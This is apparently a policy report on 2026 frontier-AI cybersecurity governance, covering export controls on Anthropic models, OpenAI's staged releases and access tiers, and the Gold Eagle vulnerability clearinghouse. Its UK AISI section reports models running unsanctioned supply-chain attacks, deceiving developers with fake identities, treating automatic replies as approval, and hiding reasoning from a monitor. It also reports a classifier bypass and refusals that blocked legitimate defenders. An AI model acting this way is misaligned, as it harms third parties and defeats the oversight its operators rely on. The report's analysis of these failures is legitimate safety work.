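Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters.

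Administration officials, by contrast, said the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, Fox Business reported. They do not appear to have published evidence for this. Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete, because it shows that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but not how far a determined attacker could have taken the bypass on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a strong incentive to say so. Its first statement also mentioned only minor, already known flaws and did not mention the exploit code. Even so, the public evidence favours Anthropic's account.

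Distrust over who was receiving Mythos is the better explanation for why the order also covered Mythos 5. The bypass can't explain that, because Mythos 5's users already had permission to do much of what Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

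According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That fits both the concern in the letter about foreign military intelligence and Kessler's statement to the House that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon's finding may have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

### The terms of the return

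On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) notes that the public did not learn which ones. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed under the controls.

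Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it did not publish the number of attempts behind that figure. The figure is little evidence of how well the classifier stops other bypasses, some of which Anthropic expects people to find. The classifier also blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had become worse.

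CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its results. If Anthropic's summary is fair, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the shutdown. Kessler told the House that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models, but the published account of his testimony does not include what CAISI had concluded before 12 June.

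Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. The company promised that when a new model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

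When he announced the withdrawal, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Executive Order 14409 does not grant any power to approve a model.

### What defenders and foreign customers lost

| Users | Model lost on 12 June | When access returned | Time without it |
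| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public and businesses, worldwide | Fable 5 | From 1 July, later on other companies' cloud platforms | At least 18 days |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | About 14 days |
| Other Glasswing partners with Mythos 5, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | After the controls ended on 30 June, on dates not made public | At least 18 days |

The last row is the least certain. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. A one-line update the next day said that access to both models was restored but did not specify for whom. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was reportedly open only to some verified US organisations until October, so foreign defenders may have waited much longer than 18 days.

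Security teams probably lost less than the shutdown suggests. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which should include Mythos Preview, so partners could presumably go back to the model they had used since April. Fable 5's users lost a strong programming assistant, but its classifiers had already blocked them from using it to search for flaws. In June and July, Epoch AI's counts of serious flaws stayed far above their earlier record, so the discovery of flaws did not collapse, though the counts can't show what defenders would have found with Mythos 5.

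Two weeks is about 11% of a four-month head start, and 18 days is about 15%. Both periods are shorter than the 30-day review the executive order allows, but the export-control order interrupted work already under way without notice, whereas a review delays the start of work. If libpane's maintainers had been using Mythos 5 to check their fix that Friday, they would have had to finish with another model or by hand.

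The order did lasting damage to foreign customers' confidence in American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the strongest models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from an ally. They add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, so the danger of depending on foreign models lies mainly in the future. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

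The order also undercut the administration's own trade policy. Since July 2025 the administration had been promoting packages of American AI systems to allies, a programme described in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). In a US Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, five senators warned that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, since share prices rise for many reasons. But foreign customers do have a reason to switch, because Washington cannot disable a Chinese model whose weights they have downloaded to their own machines.

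### What the testing before launch had left open

Fable 5 went through much the same kind of government testing that Executive Order 14409 was meant to encourage, but it stayed on the market for only three days. The testers missed Amazon's bypass, which is not a serious failing, because a test lasts a few weeks and far more people try to get around the safeguards afterward. Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find narrow bypasses and that it knew of no way to prevent them all.

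The more important failure was that Anthropic and the government had not agreed on what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic saw a narrow bypass as an expected drawback of releasing any model, while officials saw it as proof that the safeguards had failed. More testing would not have settled this, because they disagreed about how much risk to accept.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion.

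A shared scale for scoring jailbreaks would have given both sides a more useful subject for debate on 12 June than a deadline. But the proposed scale has two weaknesses. A jailbreak's score falls whenever weaker models catch up, even if the harm it can do stays the same. The companies drafting the scale also sell models or access to them, so they would be grading their own products unless a body such as CAISI did the scoring.

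### A compulsory power beside a voluntary framework

There is a reasonable case that the government was right to act. The framework for voluntary reviews was still seven weeks from completion, and the executive order gave officials no way to stop a model they thought dangerous. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The dispute was also short. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department needed "just two weeks" to reach the partial release of 26 June.

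But export control was a poor tool for the job because it restricts access by nationality, which is a very weak indicator of whether someone will misuse a model. Under the letter, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Osaka could not. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart. Anthropic also received no written details of the concern, and in August the senators were still asking how an affected company could submit evidence or appeal.

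The order also made government review less voluntary in practice. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, though Executive Order 14409 contains no such requirement. In July, Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the executive order's process. Officials had used those tools against Anthropic even though it had given the government its model to test and announced the release in advance.

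A developer therefore takes a risk if it declines a review, even though accepting one would give it no assurance. A licence would be better for the developer because it at least specifies what the holder may sell. Congress could keep an emergency power and still require officials to give written reasons for a restriction, hear the company's evidence within days, and let the restriction lapse unless they renew it.

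On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released its next model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, without having received a similar letter.

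## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: staged releases by OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, together with two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, but held Sol back. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had already shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. The public got the models on 9 July. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much more dangerous, followed in September. In late November, most verified defenders still had Astra only with the same safeguards as the public.

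### Thirteen days with selected partners

GPT-5.6 Sol, which later helped find the October PHP flaws, was strong at cyber work but below the level that worried OpenAI most. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and built parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Before the preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Outside testers kept looking for weaknesses while the partners worked.

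Reports differ on how much say officials had over who the partners were. OpenAI said the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which suggests only that it told officials their names. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote that, according to OpenAI, the government had to clear customers first. They also reported that OpenAI described the procedure as one where it shared names and the government gave feedback.

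That description is probably closest to what happened, and it would explain both versions. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to shut down two models, apparently in part because officials distrusted one of the recipients. After that, OpenAI was unlikely to insist on a partner officials disliked. No rejected partner has been publicly named, so it is unclear whether officials ever used this influence.

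The public release also seems to have waited for White House approval. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI executives. The report does not establish which agency ran the tests or what it found. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. OpenAI complied with the request but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

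Partners could use the model while testing continued, so the review did not shorten their head start. Everyone else waited 13 days, or about 11% of a four-month head start. As worded, Executive Order 14409 suggests a different sequence, in which the government has a model for up to 30 days before any partner does. The GPT-5.6 preview is a useful precedent for letting the review overlap with partner access.

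It is less clear that the preview helped much with defence. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* quotes two early testers, the heads of MagicPath AI and the chatbot platform T3 Chat, neither of which is a security company. The head of MagicPath AI had been testing the model for months, so his access began well before the preview. The head of T3 Chat complained of losing access for a time, possibly because the government's request had reduced the number of testers.

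### How Daybreak works

GPT-5.6 Sol has been available to everyone since 9 July, with safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited cyber requests, and classifiers check its answers as it writes them. In high-risk cases, the model may pause while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI also reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, because it can learn more from a long series of questions about one hospital's servers than from a single question about a memory error.

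Defenders who need help with work that these safeguards block can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April it also announced grants for security teams. The research firms Calif and Trail of Bits were among the first recipients (VPN Central, *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*).

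By late November, OpenAI offered these levels of access:

| Access | Who can get it | Main cyber work | Safeguards on Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Ordinary users | Reviewing code, writing fixes, planning defences | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Standard, though some other models refuse less |
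| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Developing exploits, authorised penetration tests | Fewer refusals, plus access to specialised cyber models |

An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Without the key requirement, someone who stole a verified defender's password would also get the defender's permissions. Organisations must describe their security work and how they intend to use the model. Governments have a separate application form, according to an OpenAI help page from August. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve the security of others, and a large contract does not guarantee approval.

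Even after approval, the safeguards stay at their standard setting until the user turns Daybreak on. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Daybreak doesn't automatically exempt them from data retention, so OpenAI can usually review what they did. The most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and OpenAI's API accepts requests for it only from approved network addresses.

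All this suits a security team better than the hospital that runs libpane, which probably has nobody to fill in the forms or judge the results. Such an organisation can instead hire an approved firm to use OpenAI's restricted models on its behalf. Pipeline lists Cisco, Sophos, EY and PwC among these partners. The partner keeps the access, agrees with the customer on what to test, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI also lets partners build selected functions into security products that customers already use. Both routes let more organisations benefit without OpenAI having to vet an account for each one.

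### The first "Critical" rating

On 7 August OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

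OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework also required the company to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but that score is weaker evidence than it looks because the model had probably learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one from 2024 and used that to run its own code.

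OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious flaws that became public in the same engine between June and August, after the model's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that the maintainers did not know about. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

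OpenAI did this expert testing itself, but results from outside the company broadly support the rating. For example, Astra later succeeded on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, where its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. However, Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's tests, which suggests that it still had limits.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September (OECD, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*, 2026), and then released it to the public. The public version had stronger safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of a set of requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work, more often than it wanted.

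OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work first, and then extend that access through Daybreak Blue. Nearly three months later, Blue users still had Astra only with standard safeguards, and the same was true of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. Anthropic, by contrast, had included its less restricted Mythos 5.1 in every tier of its own programme since October, although with many limits in the lowest tier.

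If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, one comparable to Astra could appear in early January 2027. By late November, Blue users had spent about two thirds of those four months without the access OpenAI had planned for them, though they could review and repair code with Astra and use the somewhat weaker GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. If the restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, OpenAI needs to give the verified defenders in its queue that access before a comparable open-weight model appears.

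### What governments tested before the release

In its August warning, OpenAI promised to have "relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organisations test Astra. UK AISI tested it before the release. It is much less clear what US agencies did. CAISI has a testing agreement with OpenAI, but no US agency is known to have published results for the model, and there is no public confirmation that Astra went through the August framework. The 27 days between the warning and the rollout were enough for most of a 30-day review, but OpenAI attributed the delay to its own work on safeguards.

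UK AISI did not have time to run every test it wanted, and it did not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks. In its simulated cyber attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, which made the reasoning harder to follow.

The main British findings about Astra's behaviour came out on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that UK AISI tested the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release but also published that result late, on 1 December, about two weeks after the public got the model. British officials may have warned some operators privately, but anyone who relied on the published result learned of the danger only after the model was on sale. Publishing after release loses much of the early warning that a pre-release review can provide.

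### Attacks that nobody had asked for

The September findings were about what Astra does on its own initiative. UK AISI gave it a difficult simulated security test and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks. The model carried out a complete supply-chain attack on software outside the test in 29.2% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

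A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target trusts. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a copy of the hospital's appointment system. The model can't find a way in, so it poses as a volunteer, sends libpane's maintainers an improvement containing hidden malicious code, and waits for the hospital to install the new version. If the maintainers accept the change, thousands of other programs that contain libpane become vulnerable too.

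Astra did much the same in the simulation. It created fake identities to deceive developers, and when a security reviewer correctly objected, it used fake accounts to argue against the review. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, and the attacks became occasional. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

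These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. In the company's test, based on the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs without safeguards, and Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, suspects that OpenAI suppressed particular kinds of bad behaviour without removing the underlying cause, according to Transformer. UK AISI also modelled its test on the summer's incidents, but it put the model in a different situation, and the behaviour reappeared. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

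The exact rate may be unreliable. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites an earlier UK AISI figure of at most 12%, from runs where the instructions did not make clear whether the internet was in scope. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentage, and suggests that the more capable model was also more likely to exceed its instructions.

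This is a problem for any programme that gives trusted partners a less restricted model. Daybreak checks whether the user is honest and has permission to test a system, but such a user could still start a model that attacks somebody else. This kind of accident has happened at UK AISI, where AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during what the institute called a routine cyber evaluation. In October, AISI published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. If a government testing institute can lose control of an agent this way, so can a bank's security team.

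Partners get a slightly different version from the one UK AISI tested, because Daybreak Red relaxes some safeguards and keeps others. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor on every deployment in which Astra uses tools. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, and stops any task that appears to exceed what the user authorised.

How well this works depends on what the monitor can see. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning. A monitor that saw only that reasoning missed many of the attacks, while one that also saw the model's actions caught all of them.

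Partners should therefore keep a less restricted model on a network with no route to the public internet wherever the work allows, and have a person approve anything that leaves the network. This is feasible when partners are searching their own source code, but harder when they are responding to a live attack, because the affected systems are usually online and nobody has time to build a copy of them.

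### When the safeguards block a defender

OpenCode, a company that makes an AI programming tool, had such an emergency in October. An attacker got into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire and reached keys stored by 1.4% of the users of its paid platform. The keys let the platform use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the users' expense. One user put his losses at $1,700, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). The first exposure may have happened early on 17 October.

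OpenCode's team used frontier models to investigate the attack, which worked until they reached code that looked malicious, which the models refused to analyse. Meanwhile, the attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours, and the team had to keep its defensive agents running throughout. The refusals ended when OpenAI admitted OpenCode to Daybreak Blue. OpenCode had applied before the attack, and the approval happened to arrive during it.

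Hugging Face had run into the same problem in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, after American models' safeguards got in the way. An attacker can use such a model just as easily. In both cases the restrictions slowed the people who obeyed them and had no effect on attackers who used other models.

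It is uncertain how much harm the refusals did. They did not cause the theft at OpenCode, since the attacker had reached the keys before the investigation began, and no one has shown that users lost more money because the analysis took longer. AI companies have a good reason for the filters, because a criminal who wants to improve malware can claim to be its victim. Only a check on the person can distinguish a real victim from a criminal, and OpenCode's experience suggests that the check has to happen before the attack.

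OpenAI has committed $1 billion to giving defenders access to Daybreak, including subsidised use of the models and other support, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. That is ten times the credits Anthropic set aside for Glasswing in April. The subsidy makes Daybreak affordable for more organisations, but they still have to apply, provide additional personal information and wait for a decision, so money would not have got OpenCode its access any sooner.

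Writing in Mint, Dagher and Xiao, two students at Yale Law School, propose an emergency service for organisations under cyberattack. An organisation would contact the US government and get monitored access to top models, without guardrails, for a limited time such as 72 hours. The government often learns of an attack before the victim does. CISA has sent more than 4,300 warnings of break-ins since late 2022, and nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations use its free scanning service, so it already knows many of the likely callers. Dagher and Xiao expect the law against lying to a federal agency to deter impostors.

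That threat would do little to deter a criminal in another country. Someone who has broken into a company may also control its email and could convincingly ask for help in its name. CISA would have to confirm the request by calling a contact it had already verified. It can do this for organisations in its scanning service, but may not be able to for a maker of programming tools.

Removing every guardrail also goes further than OpenCode needed. It needed a model that would read malicious code, which Blue allows, not one that would write exploits. In light of UK AISI's results, giving an exhausted team an unrestricted Astra on a live network seems likely to cause another incident.

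A more modest version would approve defenders in advance. OpenAI and CISA could offer Blue access to every organisation in the scanning service and leave it switched off until an attack begins. The organisations would need to set up their accounts and security keys beforehand, and companies such as OpenCode would need another way to join. But checking applicants' identities, which is the slow part, would be finished before an attack.

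## Gold Eagle: the United States clearinghouse for vulnerabilities

Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to help handle the flaws that AI models find. It would collect reports of flaws, check them and help get fixes to the people who need them. Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

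Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls this an unusual role for the Treasury. At launch, the administration did not specify which agency would run daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon managed Gold Eagle together. CISA appears to do most of the work that officials have described in any detail.

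### The path of a report

If a bank uses a model to scan the software it depends on and finds the libpane flaw along with 300 others, it can send them all to Gold Eagle, which CISA built to take in AI-generated reports in bulk. CISA asks people with a traditional report to keep using VINCE, a web platform it operates with Carnegie Mellon University.

The public form for such reports, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions required for an attack and, if possible, proof that the flaw is real. Reporters may use a pseudonym. CISA planned to launch a successor platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and to require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November.

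Gold Eagle then checks the reports and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that a report meeting CISA's requirements opens a case in VINCE, where the usual coordinated disclosure begins. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the reporter.

At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would work together to rank and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official said that the clearinghouse was already receiving and validating flaws, but that its administrators were still creating a way to distribute the findings without leaks.

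| Step | What should happen | What is publicly documented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | Companies send AI-found flaws in bulk, and others use VINCE | CISA's guidance and a reporting form |
| Sorting | Software checks reports, removes duplicates and picks out urgent ones | The purpose, but not the error rate or how the software ranks flaws |
| Disclosure | A VINCE case brings together the reporter, the vendor and CISA | An established process, older than Gold Eagle |
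| Repair | Engineers from industry and government help to write fixes | A promise made at the launch |
| Distribution | Findings and fixes reach agencies and infrastructure operators | A stated goal, with the system unfinished in July |

The documented steps would save libpane's maintainers some work. If a browser maker and a security firm had found the same flaw as the bank, the maintainers would get one checked report instead of three unchecked ones. Good validation could also remove most of the 11 days they spent reproducing the crash in the original example. But they then needed 35 days to write the fix, and the hospital installed it 35 days after publication. Gold Eagle can save much more time in those later steps, but only if it delivers the parts that officials have promised but not documented.

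Wiley Rein says Gold Eagle is meant to send validated information faster to software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure. Operators who get it before a fix exists can disconnect or watch the affected machines, but early distribution also risks letting thousands more people know about an unfixed flaw. CISA's usual practice of simultaneous publication avoids this risk by making operators wait. Officials do not appear to have said publicly which approach Gold Eagle will follow.

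### What Gold Eagle had become by the autumn

On 28 October, Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, MeriTalk reports. An AI system would first sort the submissions and pick out those that people should examine.

Even 200,000 cases would be more than all the published flaws that Mosk studied, which covered nearly three years. Many cases would turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, which is why sorting them matters. But Gazlay was describing preparations, and the government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many it has confirmed, or how many fixes have followed.

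Without such figures, the clearinghouse will be difficult to judge even after it has run for a year. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, published soon after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, recommended measuring repair rates and the time to a fix before and after a new programme starts. The disclosures in the summer of 2026 were so unusual that the government cannot easily reconstruct a baseline later.

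### The case for leaving most flaws alone

Gazlay also argued that organisations should not try to fix every flaw. "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," he said, because an attacker may have no practical way to use a flaw, or the affected system may sit deep inside a network. Before telling anyone to act, he wants proof that someone can exploit the flaw and evidence of which systems it affects. He advised agencies to start with systems that face the internet and flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

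Mosk's data support him, since attackers exploited only about 1% of published flaws within two months. A hospital with two IT technicians gains more from fixing that 1% promptly than from working through the whole list in order of publication. Gazlay added that attackers still use familiar methods to get into critical infrastructure every day, and that better login controls and network segmentation would help stop them.

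However, the flaws that make up the 1% can change. Gazlay described how his team used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw that could only crash a program into one that let an attacker run commands remotely. A defender who had been right to ignore the original flaw would then have needed to address it.

So the ranking has to change as new evidence arrives, and defenders need to know what software they are running. The hospital in the libpane example might not realise that its appointment system contains libpane. Gazlay urged agencies to keep inventories of their systems and to demand a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, from each vendor. With these lists, the hospital could search for libpane on the day the maintainers published the fix.

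### Directive 26-04

CISA had already turned this argument into a rule for federal agencies. On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the executive order, it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies how quickly to install security updates. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
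- Does the flaw appear in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Each of the four questions has two answers, so there are 16 combinations. CISA answers the last three questions for every CVE entry, and each agency must answer the first for its own systems. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* lists the possible deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. In the worst combination, an agency has three days to update and must also investigate whether an attacker got in before the update.

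A federal veterans' hospital might run the same appointment system as the libpane hospital, open to the internet. An attacker can automate the attack and take full control, but nobody has used the flaw yet, so the strictest rule does not apply. If CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue, the hospital has three days to install the fix and must look for signs of a break-in.

The directive binds federal civilian agencies. It does not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it puts no duty on private hospitals, banks or power companies. It does not directly bind contractors either, but agencies must review their contracts to make sure contractors who run federal systems can meet the deadlines. Agencies have until 7 December to comply, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

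CISA began to use the new deadlines well before that date. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, found that of the 11 flaws CISA added to the catalogue between 24 and 27 August, six had to be fixed within three days and five within 14 days. Two of those five dated from 2015, so even old flaws are given deadlines once attackers are using them.

One of the six shows how the ranking can fail. On 30 June Citrix described a flaw in its NetScaler products, which manage traffic to companies' servers, as a memory error that could make the products stop working. On 14 August the security firm watchTowr published a working exploit that let an attacker run commands without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 26 August, eight weeks after Citrix's announcement. Anyone who relied on Citrix's description during those eight weeks would have given the flaw a low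 priority.

Wiley Rein calls the three-day limit "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance did not cover flaws that have no fix yet, or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw. The limit is strict, but the alternative is to leave an exposed machine open to a known attack, and an agency that can't install a fix can ask CISA about special cases. A more serious weakness is that the deadline usually depends on CISA listing the flaw in its catalogue of past attacks. If AI shortens the time between publication and attack to a few hours, an agency that obeys the directive may still install the fix too late.

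CISA also told agencies in August that the CVE system does not list every flaw. A mistake in how one agency has set up its website or logins often gets no CVE number because it exists nowhere else, but the agency should still correct it. Gold Eagle focuses on shared software, so it will not help much with these mistakes.

### Whether another clearinghouse is needed

Several private programmes were already working on software vulnerabilities when Gold Eagle began. Cybersecurity Dive describes two that had just started: Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, which helps open-source projects find and handle flaws, and Athena, in which the security company Chainguard coordinates similar work with firms such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Moussouris adds Lightwell, through which IBM and Red Hat sell fixes. She argues that Gold Eagle overlaps with all three and can prevent duplicate scanning only among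 its own participants, because outside researchers will keep searching wherever they like.

Gold Eagle has limited overlap with the CVE system because it handles flaws before publication, and a case that ends in disclosure would normally produce a CVE entry. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. Unlike Akrites and Athena, the government has direct contact with federal agencies and many infrastructure operators.

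That reply would be stronger if outsiders knew who was taking part. The administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would join. If a large AI developer reports only to Akrites and a large bank only to Gold Eagle, the maintainers may still receive two reports of the same flaw. To avoid this, the clearinghouses would have to compare open cases, perhaps by exchanging coded descriptions that hide the details.

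Gold Eagle also needs enough staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that it "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because security teams already had more fixes to install than they could manage (*US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). He said federal agencies were already missing deadlines for fixing flaws in CISA's catalogue. The executive order directed officials to check whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that find flaws, and to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity staff. According to Biometric Update, neither instruction guarantees new money or enough workers.

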